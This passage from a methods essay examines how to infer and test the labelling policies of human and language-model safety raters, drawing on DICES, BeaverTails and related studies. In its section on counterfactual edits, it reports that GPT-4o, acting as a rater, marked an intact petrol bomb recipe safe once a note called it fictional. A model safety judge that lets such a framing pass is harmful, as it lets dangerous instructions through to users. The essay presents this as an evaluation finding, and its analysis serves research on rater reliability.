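The remaining tests concern the rater's policy, not why she follows it. The easiest is to predict labels that the researcher did not use for fitting. A good score has to be well above what a model would get by always guessing her more common label. The score also has to be judged against a ceiling below perfect accuracy, because no model can predict her slips.

Her repeated labels, which give her error rate e, also provide the ceiling. If she agrees with herself on a share a of repeated items, a perfect model of her policy has an accuracy of:

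Ceiling = 1 − e = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Self-agreement of 82%, for example, gives a ceiling of 90%. Suppose the fitted model is right about 80% of new labels, and always guessing "safe" would be right about 60%. The model has then captured two thirds of what any model could:

(80 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 2/3

This calculation assumes that she is equally likely to slip on every item. Suppose instead that she labels 64% of items consistently and the other 36% at random. She still agrees with herself 82% of the time, on the 64% and half of the rest. A perfect model would now also be right 82% of the time, so the fitted model has captured 20 of the 22 available points, or 91%. However her errors are spread, the ceiling lies between her self-agreement and the figure from the formula, so it is best to report both ends of this range.

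Most researchers never measure self-agreement. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that only 56 of the more than 80,000 publications in the main archive of research on language processing reported it. In its experiment, 16 people labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then relabelled them two weeks later. On offensive language, they agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with one another 68.3%. This puts the ceiling for these items between 74% and 85%. It would be higher for an ordinary batch, because the researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

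Many of the publications in that review repeated items within a single session, when people can remember their first answers. This raises self-agreement and therefore the ceiling, so a good model looks worse than it is. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who rated the similarity of two responses saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order. They also saw pairs of identical responses, and gave 46 of 48 the top score. A rater who fails this check is probably not paying attention, so her low self-agreement is weak evidence that the items are hard.

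Model raters also need to label the same items more than once, because Clifford and colleagues found that they contradict themselves too. Oesterling and colleagues don't report how often their model raters agreed with themselves, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 19% their logistic model of GPT-4o could have predicted.

### Her rule or everyone's

A researcher also has to test the rule against the rater's own labels. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou et al., 2021) estimates how consistent individual raters are, uses this to separate their stable opinions from noise, and compares a system's predictions with those opinions. This lowered the measured AUC of a toxic comment detector from .95 to .73. A system can therefore score well on the usual measures and still predict individual raters' opinions poorly.

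A rule that predicts a rater's own labels well may only capture views that all raters share. Oesterling and colleagues found that any two of their model raters disagreed on 10% to 20% of BeaverTails texts. Copying another model's labels would therefore predict GPT-4o's with 80% to 90% accuracy, and the logistic model fitted to GPT-4o's own labels was 81% accurate. The fitted model is far easier to read, but its accuracy is not evidence that it captures anything specific to GPT-4o.

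A fairer test is whether a rater's model predicts her labels better than models fitted to other raters do. Suppose her model correctly predicts 80% of her new labels and a colleague's model predicts 78%. Most of what her model contains is then common to both, and presenting it as her personal policy would be misleading. The researcher can learn more by having her label further items on which the two models disagree.

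Raters' labels often reflect individual tendencies. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came mainly from stable tendencies of particular raters. If all the raters had been aiming at the same answer, the disagreement would have come mostly from ambiguous items.

### Refitting on resampled labels

Refitting the model to resampled labels shows whether the rule depends on just a few of them. With 400 labelled items, the researcher draws 400 at random with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher fits the model to this sample, repeats the process 1,000 times, and records how often each feature reappears in the rule and how much its weight varies.

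Near-duplicates left in the feature list, such as "weaponry" and "weapons", should count as one feature here. Otherwise each may look unreliable even though every refit gave weight to one or the other.

Oesterling and colleagues modeled the majority label within each demographic group in DICES. They ran 1,000 refits, each with 80% of the data, and almost all the weights were stable. One person's labels are noisier than a group's majority, so the result may not hold for a single rater.

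Their intervals may also be too narrow. They don't say whether they drew the 80% with or without replacement. Samples drawn without replacement overlap so much that refits differ less than fits to new data would. For ordinary estimates, the spread would be √(1/0.8 − 1) = 0.5 times the true standard error, so the intervals would be half as wide as they should be.

Refitting can't expose a rule that depends on the dataset, such as the one about vaccination. Oesterling and colleagues print logistic models for two raters on two datasets, and counting the features that the models share gives an awkward result:

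| Models compared | Number of features in each | Features in both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, both on BeaverTails | 16 and 15 | 13 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, both on WildGuardMix | 17 and 12 | 10 |
| GPT-4o on BeaverTails and on WildGuardMix | 16 and 17 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B on BeaverTails and on WildGuardMix | 15 and 12 | 2 |

Two different raters have nearly the same recovered rule on one dataset, but the rules recovered for a single rater on two datasets differ enough to look like they came from different raters. GPT-4o's policy surely covers both weapons and offensive content, but the BeaverTails labels came from the drugs and weapons category, so the rule recovered there gives weight to weapons. Each recovered rule describes only the part of a rater's policy that its dataset could show. A researcher who wants to claim more should test the fitted rule on items from another source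 without refitting it. Oesterling and colleagues used the same list of features on both datasets but fitted new models to each.

### Planted policies

In the tests so far, the researcher doesn't know the right answer. Oesterling and colleagues created a case with a known answer by instructing GPT-4o to act as two raters. "Alice" was told to treat anything about weapons as safe, and "Bob" anything about drugs. They fitted a model to each rater's labels and listed the features that only one model used. The features unique to Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those unique to Bob's all concerned weapons, as the instructions implied.

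The method therefore passed a test it could have failed, but the test was easy because each planted rater ignored an entire topic and the feature list covered both topics in detail. Real raters differ in subtler ways, such as how much weight they give to the user's prompt.

A list of the features that only one model uses also leaves out the size of the weights. In the same comparison of GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B on BeaverTails, five features appear in only one of the two fitted models: "toxicity", "danger", "substance use", "precaution" and "actionability". The largest of their weights is 0.163, compared with more than 1.1 for "weaponry" in both models. An auditor who saw only the list might think that the two raters disagreed about danger. To see how many such differences arise by chance, the researcher can split one rater's labels in half at random, fit a model to each half, and compare the two.

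A harder series of planted tests could run in this order:

1. Invent weights for the features, generate labels for the real items from those weights, and reverse 10% of the labels at random. If the method can't recover the weights, the researcher has too few labels or too much overlap between features.
2. Instruct a model rater to follow a subtle rule, such as being stricter about responses to harmful prompts. The model reads the text itself, so this also tests whether the features were marked correctly.
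3. Plant a rule that depends on something missing from the feature list, such as sarcasm. The method can't recover this rule, so the question is whether it predicts badly enough to alert the researcher or produces a plausible substitute.
4. Pay a few people to label one batch by an assigned rule. They will misread some items and forget the rule now and then, as ordinary raters do.

Passing these tests shows that the method can recover certain kinds of policy from a certain number of labels, but a particular rater's policy may be of a different kind, so the rule recovered from her labels could still be wrong.

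### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit tests a particular rater's rule directly. If the rule gives weight to a feature, removing that feature from an item should make her less likely to mark the item unsafe. The cue-swap test for model raters uses the same logic with labels such as dates. Oesterling and colleagues ran their version in four steps:

1. Take an item that the rater marked unsafe.
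2. Use the fitted model to find the features behind its "unsafe" prediction.
3. Have GPT-4o change the item as little as possible, so as to remove or alter those features.
4. Check whether the fitted model and the rater both change their verdicts.

If an edit changes the fitted model's label but not the rater's, the feature probably happened to occur in unsafe items without affecting the rater. Oesterling and colleagues report that the edits changed a large proportion of the raters' labels to "safe", and that the fitted models matched the raters on most of the edited items. Edits based on the logistic models changed more labels than edits based on the rule lists. The rule lists matched the GPT raters better, and the logistic models matched the Qwen raters better.

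They conclude that their models capture features that cause the raters' decisions, but the printed examples support a weaker conclusion. In one, GPT-4o turned advice on posting a bomb into advice on posting a gift. Almost any theory of any rater predicts that this edit changes the label, so the result isn't evidence for one recovered rule over another. Edits based on a different rater's model would be a useful control. If they changed just as many of the original rater's labels, the edits would give no evidence that the recovered rule is that rater's own.

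In another example, the response describes how to make methamphetamine. The edited version is still about making the drug, but it no longer names the ingredients, and GPT-4o marked it safe. The label apparently depended on how specific the instructions were. Neither of the models fitted to GPT-4o's BeaverTails labels has a feature for specificity.

Some edits only added a disclaimer. As a rater, GPT-4o marked an intact petrol bomb recipe as safe once it had a note saying the description was fictional. For a safety team, this may be the experiment's most important finding about GPT-4o's policy, and neither kind of fitted model can represent it.

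The matching score is also flawed because it counts every edited item on which the fitted model and the rater agree, including those that both still call unsafe. An edit that changed neither verdict could therefore count as a success. Reporting how often both verdicts changed would avoid this.

### One model in too many roles

GPT-4o proposed the features, served as one of the raters, played both Alice and Bob, and wrote the edits. This overlap matters most for the edits. Oesterling and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change each text so that the fitted model's prediction would change from "unsafe" to "safe", and it could do this by writing whatever it considers safe. When GPT-4o was also the rater, it would then tend to label the edited text "safe" even if the fitted model was wrong about its policy.

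The planted test has a similar weakness. GPT-4o listed the features, so they probably divided up drugs and weapons the way GPT-4o does when it plays Alice or Bob. Its features may suit a human rater less well.

This problem affects the Qwen results less, because GPT-4o did not supply those labels. The fitted models also matched the Qwen raters on most edited items. But models from different companies may share many ideas about what is safe. The evidence would be stronger if the rating, the feature list and the editing each came from different models or people.

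Oesterling and colleagues tested edits only on model raters. Their findings about people, such as that some DICES raters judged the user's prompt, rest on rules fitted to existing labels. These findings are plausible, but nobody has edited the prompts to see whether those raters' labels change.

### Testing edits on people

The rater who labelled 400 items marked 40% of harmless responses to harmful prompts as unsafe. The logistic model predicts that this figure will fall to 5% if the harmful prompts are replaced with harmless ones, while the yes-or-no rule "unsafe if the response is harmful" predicts no change. The two were equally accurate on her original labels, but her labels on the edited items can show which predicts her judgments better.

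The response has to make sense after either prompt, or the rater may object to it because it seems odd. For example, "Please ask a pharmacist" works as a reply both to someone asking how many pills would kill a person and to someone asking whether to take the pills with food.

People remember what they have read, so the rater should not see both versions of an item close together. The researcher can choose 50 new items at random from those with the right features and show her 25 in their original form and 25 with the prompt changed. If the logistic model is right, she will mark about ten of the first group unsafe and one or two of the second, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

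Starting from items she has already marked unsafe, as in the four steps above, would exaggerate the effect. Suppose she marks 40% of all items unsafe and contradicts herself on 18% of repeats. Half of those contradictions, or 9% of all items, go from "unsafe" to "safe". So she would label 9/40, or 22.5%, of the items she first marked unsafe as safe the second time, even without an edit. Choosing items by their features avoids this problem.

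The person or model writing the edits should know which feature to remove, but not which label the researcher expects. Some edits should add the feature to items that lack it, and others should change features the fitted model gives no weight. If the rater's labels change just as often after edits to these zero-weight features, the recovered rule is incomplete. The researcher should write down all the predictions before the rater starts labelling, since almost any pattern of changes can be explained afterwards.

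This test takes about 50 labels per feature for each rater, so a developer can't use it for everything. It makes most sense for findings that would have consequences for someone, such as a conclusion that a rater has misunderstood her instructions and that her past labels should be thrown out.

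## Finding out why raters differ

Two raters may disagree about a response because one of them misread the task, because the written policy is vague, or because they have different views of what is harmful. Each cause calls for different action from the developer. Comparing the rules inferred from the raters' labels can show where they differ, but finding out why usually takes more evidence.

### Comparing two recovered rules

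Suppose a researcher has fitted one list of rules to a rater's labels and another to labels from the developer's own safety experts. Both fits have to use the same features, and preferably the same items and penalties, or the lists will differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the raters. The researcher then looks for rules that appear in only one list:

| Labels from | Unsafe if |
|---|---|
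| Experts | The response gives harmful help |
| Rater | The response gives harmful help OR the user asks for something harmful |

In this invented example, the rater's extra rule applies to 150 of 350 conversations. In 60 of them the response gives harmful help, so both lists predict "unsafe". The lists' predictions differ only on the other 90, so those are the ones to read. If she marked 63 of those 90 unsafe, but only 8 of the 190 conversations where neither rule applies, the extra rule describes how she labels.

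Reading the items also catches false differences caused by near-duplicate features, such as "false claim" and "misinformation". Oesterling and colleagues count two rules as different unless they name exactly the same features.

### Three causes of disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes, each with its own remedy:

| Cause | What has happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | A rater misunderstood or misperformed the task | Better training and quality control |
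| Policy ambiguity | The written policy can be read in more than one way | Clearer wording |
| Value pluralism | Raters hold different views of what is harmful | Deliberation about how to accommodate those views |

The wrong remedy can do damage. Retraining a rater who understood the policy but disagrees with it teaches her to hide her view, and rewriting a clear policy because one person skipped the instructions wastes everyone's time. A majority vote overrules whoever is outnumbered, regardless of which of the three causes led to the disagreement.

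Ambiguity and pluralism are hard to separate. A ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a history lesson may quote a slur, so raters will probably draw on their own views of what is harmful. Whoever clarifies the ban must then choose between those views. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that outputs should encourage "a sense of brotherhood", which nobody could make precise without deciding whose idea of brotherhood counts. One test is to show raters two possible clarifications. If they would happily apply either, the wording was the problem, but if they object to one, the disagreement is at least partly about values.

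### Three patterns in DICES-350

To judge the 350 conversations in *DICES Dataset*, by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. One "yes" made the overall label "unsafe". An in-house safety expert also labelled every conversation, and five others checked the label.

Papers on this dataset report different numbers of raters because they exclude different people. Aroyo and colleagues, who created the dataset, recruited 123 raters and removed 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, removed 11, whom they describe as disagreeing with the majority more than 80% of the time, and so report 112. Oesterling and colleagues used all 123.

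They fitted a rule list to each rater's labels and another to the expert labels, then looked for rules that only the rater had. They found three patterns:

- Some raters judged the user's behaviour instead of the model's response, which Oesterling and colleagues call an operational failure.
- Some marked it unsafe when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. They attribute this to policy ambiguity, because the policy doesn't say whether deflection is good enough.
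- Some objected when the model asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. They attribute this to ambiguity too.

They don't say how many raters followed each pattern. The comparison also finds only the ways raters were stricter than the experts, but in most disagreements the experts were stricter. According to Aroyo and colleagues, the experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe that the majority of raters called safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. To explain why the experts were stricter, a researcher would have to look at the rules that are in the experts' list but not the raters'.

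### What the labels leave open

Oesterling and colleagues are confident that the first pattern shows a misunderstanding and "not a difference in values". The labels don't establish this, since a rater who understood the instruction but disagreed with it would produce the same pattern.

Ambiguous instructions may also have been a cause. The raters' screen highlighted the chatbot's last reply, but Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content. A rater who took that literally would have judged the user's words as well. The full guidelines would help settle this, but Movva and colleagues note that the DICES paper did not include them.

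Simple slips matter more than usual here because a single "yes" makes a conversation unsafe. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" 1% of the time on each of 16 questions will mark about 15% of safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.99^16).

The patterns also overlap. In one conversation that Movva and colleagues quote, a user complains that people can't move on from the Holocaust, and the chatbot replies that it doesn't understand and asks what the Holocaust is. Of the 112 raters, 45.5% marked this reply unsafe. Those raters could have been reacting to the user's contempt, the evasive answer or the follow-up question, so the conversation fits all three patterns.

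The answers to the separate questions narrow this down a little. For the Holocaust reply, 38.4% of raters chose harmful content and only 2.7% chose misinformation, so few seem to have objected to it as false. These answers are still stated reasons, chosen from a list, and they don't show whether raters saw the harm in the prompt or the reply.

To find the cause, a researcher has to go back to the raters. She can ask what they think they should judge, then explain that only the reply counts and have them label new conversations. If their labels now follow the reply, and most other raters had understood the instruction all along, these raters probably misunderstood it. If many raters misread it in the same way, the wording needs work. A rater who understands the instruction and openly rejects it has a different view of harm.

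The remaining case is a rater who sincerely says she judges only the reply but keeps marking replies down because of their prompts. More explanation won't help her, because she already knows the rule. Showing her only the replies might help, at least when they make sense without the prompts.

A disagreement between people and a model rater can mislead in the same way. Movva and colleagues found 27 DICES conversations that GPT-4 called safe and most people called unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. They interpret this as a disagreement over whether chatbots should give sensitive advice. However, people answered eight specific questions about harm, whereas GPT-4's prompt covered harm with the single word "harmful", so the two may have been applying different instructions.

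### How much a group's extra rules explain

Oesterling and colleagues also compared groups of raters by age, gender, education and race. They fitted a rule list to the majority label within each group and listed the rules that one group had and another lacked. To check that these extra rules reflect real differences, they defined the unique rule contribution. For groups A and B, it is:

URC(A, B) = (conversations that A calls unsafe and B calls safe, where an extra rule of A applies and no shared rule does) / (all conversations that A calls unsafe and B calls safe)

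Here is the calculation for eight invented conversations:

| Conversation | Group A | Group B | Shared rule applies | Extra rule of A applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | No | Yes |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | No | Yes |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | No | No |
| 5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Yes | No |
| 6 | Safe | Safe | No | Yes |
| 7 | Safe | Safe | No | No |
| 8 | Safe | Unsafe | No | No |

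The first four conversations make up the denominator and only the first two are in the numerator, so the contribution is 2/4, or 50%. URC(B, A) would use conversation 8 and B's extra rules, so its value can be very different.

Conversation 6 has no effect on the score, although A's extra rule wrongly predicts "unsafe" there. A rule that applied to every conversation would therefore score very well. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that the extra rules apply more often where groups disagree, but the score can't show this unless the researcher also reports how often the rules apply where the groups agree.

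A bigger problem is that a close fit guarantees a high score. Suppose each list reproduces its group's labels perfectly. Whenever A says "unsafe" and B says "safe", at least one of A's rules applies and none of B's do. Any rule that applies must therefore be one of A's extras, so the contribution is 100%. This would happen even if the groups differed only by chance. The measure becomes informative when researchers calculate it on conversations they didn't use for fitting and compare the result with randomly formed groups of the same size.

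### Rules fitted to 350 labels

With so few conversations, there is a serious risk that a rule will fit a rater's labels by chance. About a third of all DICES ratings are "unsafe", or roughly 115 "unsafe" labels for a typical rater. A list of 100 features allows 4,950 two-feature rules. If 1,000 of those rules each apply to exactly four conversations, and a rater marks a third of conversations "unsafe" at random, about 12 of the rules (1,000/81) will apply only to conversations marked "unsafe". An algorithm that searches for accurate rules will find these rules even though they fit only by chance.

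Oesterling and colleagues checked the stability of their groups' logistic models, but they don't report a similar check for the rule lists. They also don't report accuracy on new conversations for individual raters.

In one of their published findings, college-educated raters had an extra rule with four conditions, including coordinated misinformation and a refusal by the model. The rule applied to a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which these raters called unsafe and raters with no more than a high school education called safe. Movva and colleagues print what appears to be the same conversation. The user asks whether to "ice or heat a cold", and the chatbot eventually recommends tea as a "classic remedy". The conversation contains no coordinated misinformation and no refusal. The small language model that marked the features probably got them wrong, and the rule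 matched the right conversation for reasons unrelated to its wording.

Another finding is easier to believe because the rule at least fits the conversation. Millennials had an extra rule against kind replies that change the subject after a false claim. It applied when a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot talked warmly about nature before asking about Mount Everest. There were only 36 Millennials, though, so it is less clear whether the rule describes them as a group.

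### Whether demographics explain the differences

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, studied demographics more directly, with 252 raters and all 1,340 conversations in the two DICES datasets. They used a Bayesian multilevel model, in which a rater's tendency to call a conversation unsafe is a sum:

tendency = α + r_i + c_j + β₁X₁ + … + β_kX_k

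Here r_i is the baseline of rater i, c_j is the baseline of conversation j, and each X records a characteristic such as an age group. Including r_i keeps the model from treating one strict rater's hundreds of labels as independent evidence about her group.

Race and gender showed no clear effect on their own, but combinations of the two showed clearer effects. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. The results for age are unusable because the paper reports them inconsistently, with older raters giving fewer "safe" ratings in one place and younger raters being more likely to say "unsafe" in another.

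Demographics added little to the model's fit. With only the baselines for raters and conversations, the model explained 58.8% of the variation. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%, and adding combinations of characteristics didn't change it. The comparison is rough, partly because 44 raters didn't report their race and the larger models probably leave them out. The comparison also can't show how much of each rater's baseline comes from her background.

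Some of the striking results are based on very few raters. Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval was 0.79 to 15.71, and there were only ten Indigenous raters in total, across all levels of education.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could learn such patterns. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a text, using five datasets that included DICES-350. They gave some versions the person's age, gender, race and education, and others an arbitrary ID number.

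For new texts rated by people in the model's training data, demographics improved predictions and the rater's ID improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID alone. For people who were not in the training data, demographics hardly helped.

The gains from demographics came mainly from raters whose combination of the four characteristics was unique. The combination identified each of these raters, so the model could use what it had learned about that person's habits. Demographics gave no consistent gain among raters who shared a common combination. Demographic information didn't help in the experiment with value profiles either.

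Groups can still differ despite these results. Movva and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of DICES in which White men were more likely than others to call conversations safe. But a real difference between groups can be useless for predicting individuals' labels. If 40% of one group and 30% of another would call a reply unsafe, the best guess for any member of either group is still "safe".

Variation within groups is also large. Across all 112 raters, the correlation between a person's ratings and GPT-4's had a standard deviation of 0.107. Within the groups that Movva and colleagues formed by race and gender, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 to 0.132, so raters in the same group often varied as much as raters overall. The dataset was too small to show whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others.

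Oesterling and colleagues say that their group rules don't show what causes the differences and shouldn't be used to predict what any individual thinks. The evidence from the other studies suggests going further and checking a group's extra rule with new raters from that group before describing it as the group's view.

### What majority voting hides

Even if demographics explain little, a majority label hides a lot of disagreement. According to AIhub's report of a talk by Lora Aroyo, about 20% of the 350 conversations got similar numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" ratings. With fewer than 20 raters, the share without a clear consensus rose to around 40% or more, and projects typically use only three to five raters. For the reply about the Holocaust, a majority of five raters drawn at random would choose "unsafe" about 42% of the time.

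A conversation's label can also depend on who rates it. In an example from Homan and colleagues, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters. A panel of only the White raters would not have had a majority for "unsafe". With 23 Black and 25 White raters, chance alone could produce a gap this wide in a few of the 350 conversations, though the history of lynching makes chance a less likely explanation here.

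Oesterling and colleagues fitted a rule list to the overall majority label and found that most groups had extra rules for conversations the majority called safe and the group called unsafe. The extra rules captured fewer of these disagreements for Gen Z, college-educated, female and White raters. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that this is because these groups are the majority, so their views already shape the overall vote. That explanation is weak for gender and race because, according to the DICES paper, there were 62 women and 61 men, and 30 White raters and 29 Black raters.

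### Adding every group's rules

Oesterling and colleagues propose protecting minority views by adding the extra rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's list, so that an item counts as unsafe if any group's rule applies to it. This is easy to do and would suit a developer who mainly fears missing a harm that only some people recognize.

But their rules can only predict "unsafe", so adding one either makes the policy stricter or leaves it unchanged. The added rules can't represent a group that thinks the majority is too strict. In the conversation about the cough, 63.4% of the 112 raters called the suggestion of tea unsafe, while the group with less education called it safe. The majority label is therefore "unsafe", and no added rule can change it to match that group's view.

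Combining the groups' rules also combines their errors. If each of 12 groups contributes rules that wrongly flag 3% of safe conversations, and the groups' errors are independent, the combined list will flag about 31% of safe conversations (1 − 0.97^12). Dividing raters into more groups raises this percentage. If one group's extra rule comes from judging the user's prompt, adding it would also mark good refusals as unsafe, and a model trained on those labels could learn to stop refusing.

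It is safer to use the extra rules to find conversations for people to discuss. Members of the group can say whether the rule describes their view, and others can say what they would lose under the stricter policy. Oesterling and colleagues suggest using social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences fairly.

### Risks to the raters

A rule recovered from a rater's labels also describes her opinions. Aroyo and colleagues report that nearly 22% of the DICES-350 conversations concern race and 14% concern politics, so the rule could reveal views that a rater would not tell an employer. The public dataset gives each rater's ID, gender, race and age group. Orlikowski and colleagues show that a few such characteristics can be enough to single someone out. A colleague who knows those details about a rater might find her row in the dataset and learn her views.

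The DICES raters signed a consent form that covered the collection of their demographic details. Agreeing to that is different from agreeing to have one's views on race or politics inferred, so a developer who plans to fit rules to individual raters should ask for separate consent.

Raters can also lose work over an inferred rule that describes them wrongly. The DICES raters were paid contractors, and a manager might drop anyone whose list of rules differs from the experts'. But even a rater who always voted with the majority would have disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. Screening out people who rush is safer than screening out people who disagree, because removing those who disagree also removes the minority views that the research is supposed to find. Raters who hear that they can lose their job over an unusual rule will also start guessing what the majority would say.

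A developer can reduce these risks by keeping fitted rules out of personnel records, letting raters see and respond to what the rules imply about them, and publishing results only for groups above a minimum size. However, a minimum size can lead researchers to combine small groups that have little in common. To protect anonymity, Homan and colleagues combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two who had not stated their race and one who had chosen "other". This combined group was an estimated 2.6 times as likely as White raters to give a rating other than "safe", but the estimate does not describe any actual community.

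## Deciding what to do when reasons and labels disagree

Once tests have confirmed that a rater's labels follow one rule while she describes another, someone has to decide which to use. The decision depends on how the mismatch arose. These invented examples show five possibilities:

| How the mismatch arose | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The reason fits the written policy, and the label is a slip | A rater writes "gives a lethal dose" but clicks "safe" | Correct the label |
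| The label fits the policy, and the reason is wrong | A rater marks a bomb recipe unsafe and blames its cheerful tone, but changing the tone never changes her labels | Keep the label and ignore the reason |
| The labels follow something the rater would disown | A rater says length shouldn't matter but keeps choosing the longer response | Remove the effect of length |
| The labels follow a harm that the policy omits | A rater marks accurate tips for extreme dieting unsafe and cites "medical misinformation", the nearest category on the form | Ask the policy team whether to add the harm |
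| The reason and the labels are both sensible, and the policy is silent | A rater says chatbots should never describe weapons but consistently lets fiction do so | Have the policy team choose, then relabel |

In the dieting example, the form had no category for eating disorders. "Medical misinformation" is a bad reason because the tips are accurate, but it may be the first sign of the missing category, and an auditor who ignores it could miss the gap.

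### Telling the cases apart

An auditor can take a mismatch through these steps:

1. Have the rater label the item again a few days later, mixed in with others. If she reverses her label, and her labels on similar items agree with her reason, the first label was a slip.
2. If the label stands, change the feature she gave as her reason. If her labels don't change, the reason is wrong.
3. Compare the rule behind her labels with the written policy. If the labels comply, keep them, even if the reason is wrong.
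4. If they don't comply, or the policy doesn't cover the feature behind them, ask her whether that feature should count. If she says no, she disowns it.
5. If she says yes, or sees a case for both rules, and the policy doesn't mention the feature, have the policy team label ten such items before they see hers. If they nearly all choose "unsafe", the policy has left out a harm. If they split, it is silent.

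If the policy covers the feature and the rater still thinks the policy is wrong, she has a different view of harm, and correcting her labels won't change that.

Auditors have to correct labels in both directions. Suppose a rater marks 400 of 1,000 items unsafe, including 30 by mistake, and also marks 30 items safe by mistake. An auditor who rechecks only the "safe" labels with alarming reasons will find the second 30 mistakes and raise the unsafe total to 430, although the correct total is 400.

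### Showing a rater her own rule

Asking a rater whether she follows the rule recovered from her labels tests her self-insight. To learn whether she endorses the rule, researchers need to ask separately whether people should label that way, since she can sensibly answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

She may also be agreeing with the rule only because it was suggested to her. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, describe four companies that changed how employees joined their retirement savings plans. Six months after being hired, 25% to 43% of employees had enrolled if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if they had to opt out. Procrastination probably explains much of this difference, but Beshears and colleagues add that suggestible people may see a default as a considered recommendation. A rater could give the same weight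 to a rule that a researcher has calculated from her own labels.

A researcher can measure how much suggestion affects raters' answers by telling two random groups about opposite rules. One group hears that some raters are stricter when the user asks for something harmful, and the other hears that some raters ignore what the user asks. Both statements are probably true, so the researcher doesn't have to lie. Each rater then says whether people should follow the rule they heard about. If 80% of the first group and 70% of the second say yes, at least half of the raters would have agreed with whichever rule they heard (80 + 70 − 100 = 50).

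For a single rater, examples work better than a general rule. The researcher can show her two of her own labels that differ only because of the prompt, and let her revise either one before explaining why she was shown the pair. Her labels on new items then show whether she applies the rule she endorsed. Those new labels may still reflect a wish to please, so checking again after a few weeks is worthwhile.

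### The case for following the labels

Labels are cheaper to collect than explanations, and they usually predict a rater's later labels better. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, for example, people's earlier choices predicted their new ones slightly better than their written instructions did.

The argument from prediction is incomplete, though, because accuracy is measured against the labels and so can't settle whether the labels or the stated reasons should have authority. If a rater always favours long responses, a model that includes length will predict her choices better than her stated reasons do, but this doesn't show that length ought to count.

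Some economists defend choices on other grounds. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available. They describe this as the most discerning standard that "never overrules choice". According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the approach's advantage is that it needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives.

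Suppose a rater picks whichever response comes first. Her choice changes when the researcher swaps the responses, so the standard ranks neither above the other, which seems right. But if she picks the longer response in either order, the standard ranks it higher, even though she would reject length as a reason for choosing it. Bernheim and Rangel allow for "principled refinements", which could include setting aside suspect choices. But to know which choices are suspect, a researcher needs evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as what the rater says about them.

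### The case for following the reasons

Beshears and colleagues distinguish the preferences that explain people's choices from "normative preferences", which represent their actual interests. Some workers put all their retirement savings into their employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so those who make this choice may misunderstand the risk rather than want it.

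"How Are Preferences Revealed?" lists five warning signs that people's choices may differ from their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and trade-offs between now and later. The first four have parallels in labelling. If a form has "safe" already selected, raters can passively accept it. Long technical responses are complex. Raters have little experience of a response's consequences because they seldom learn whether it hurt anyone. A chatbot's confident prose may influence them as marketing does.

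"Follow the choices" can fail to give an answer when a person's choices change over time. In one of their examples, an investment costs 4 and returns 6 a period later, and a person gives everything after today half weight. Planning ahead, she halves both the cost and the return, values the investment at −2 + 3 = 1, and decides to invest. When the day comes, she halves only the return, so the value is −4 + 3 = −1 and she doesn't invest. Both decisions are hers, so following her choices doesn't settle whether she should invest. Similarly, a rater might decide in advance that charm never excuses a dangerous answer and then excuse one because it is charming.

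Stated reasons may still be wrong. Beshears and colleagues treat self-reports as one of six imperfect methods that complement one another. Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008) quotes their view that self-reports should have "some standing", and that choices made after long experience deserve more weight than early ones. Raters' later labels deserve more weight only if the raters get useful feedback, since without it their policies may drift.

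Another of the six methods, structural estimation, combines a model of behaviour with explicit rules about which parts of it should count. Suppose a researcher estimates from a rater's labels that she gives a weight of 1.5 to leaving out dangerous details and 2 to being 100 words longer. Response A leaves out the details, while response B includes them and is 100 words longer. She chooses A with probability σ(1.5 − 2) ≈ 38%. The researcher can't tell from the labels which weight to drop, but if the rater and the policy team agree that length shouldn't count, he can set its weight to zero, which raises the probability to σ(1.5) ≈ 82%. He should also check that the extra words weren't useful warnings.

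### Preferences made up at the moment of asking

Both sides assume that the rater had a preference before anyone asked. Ghafouri and colleagues question this, and recommend a different treatment for each of four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
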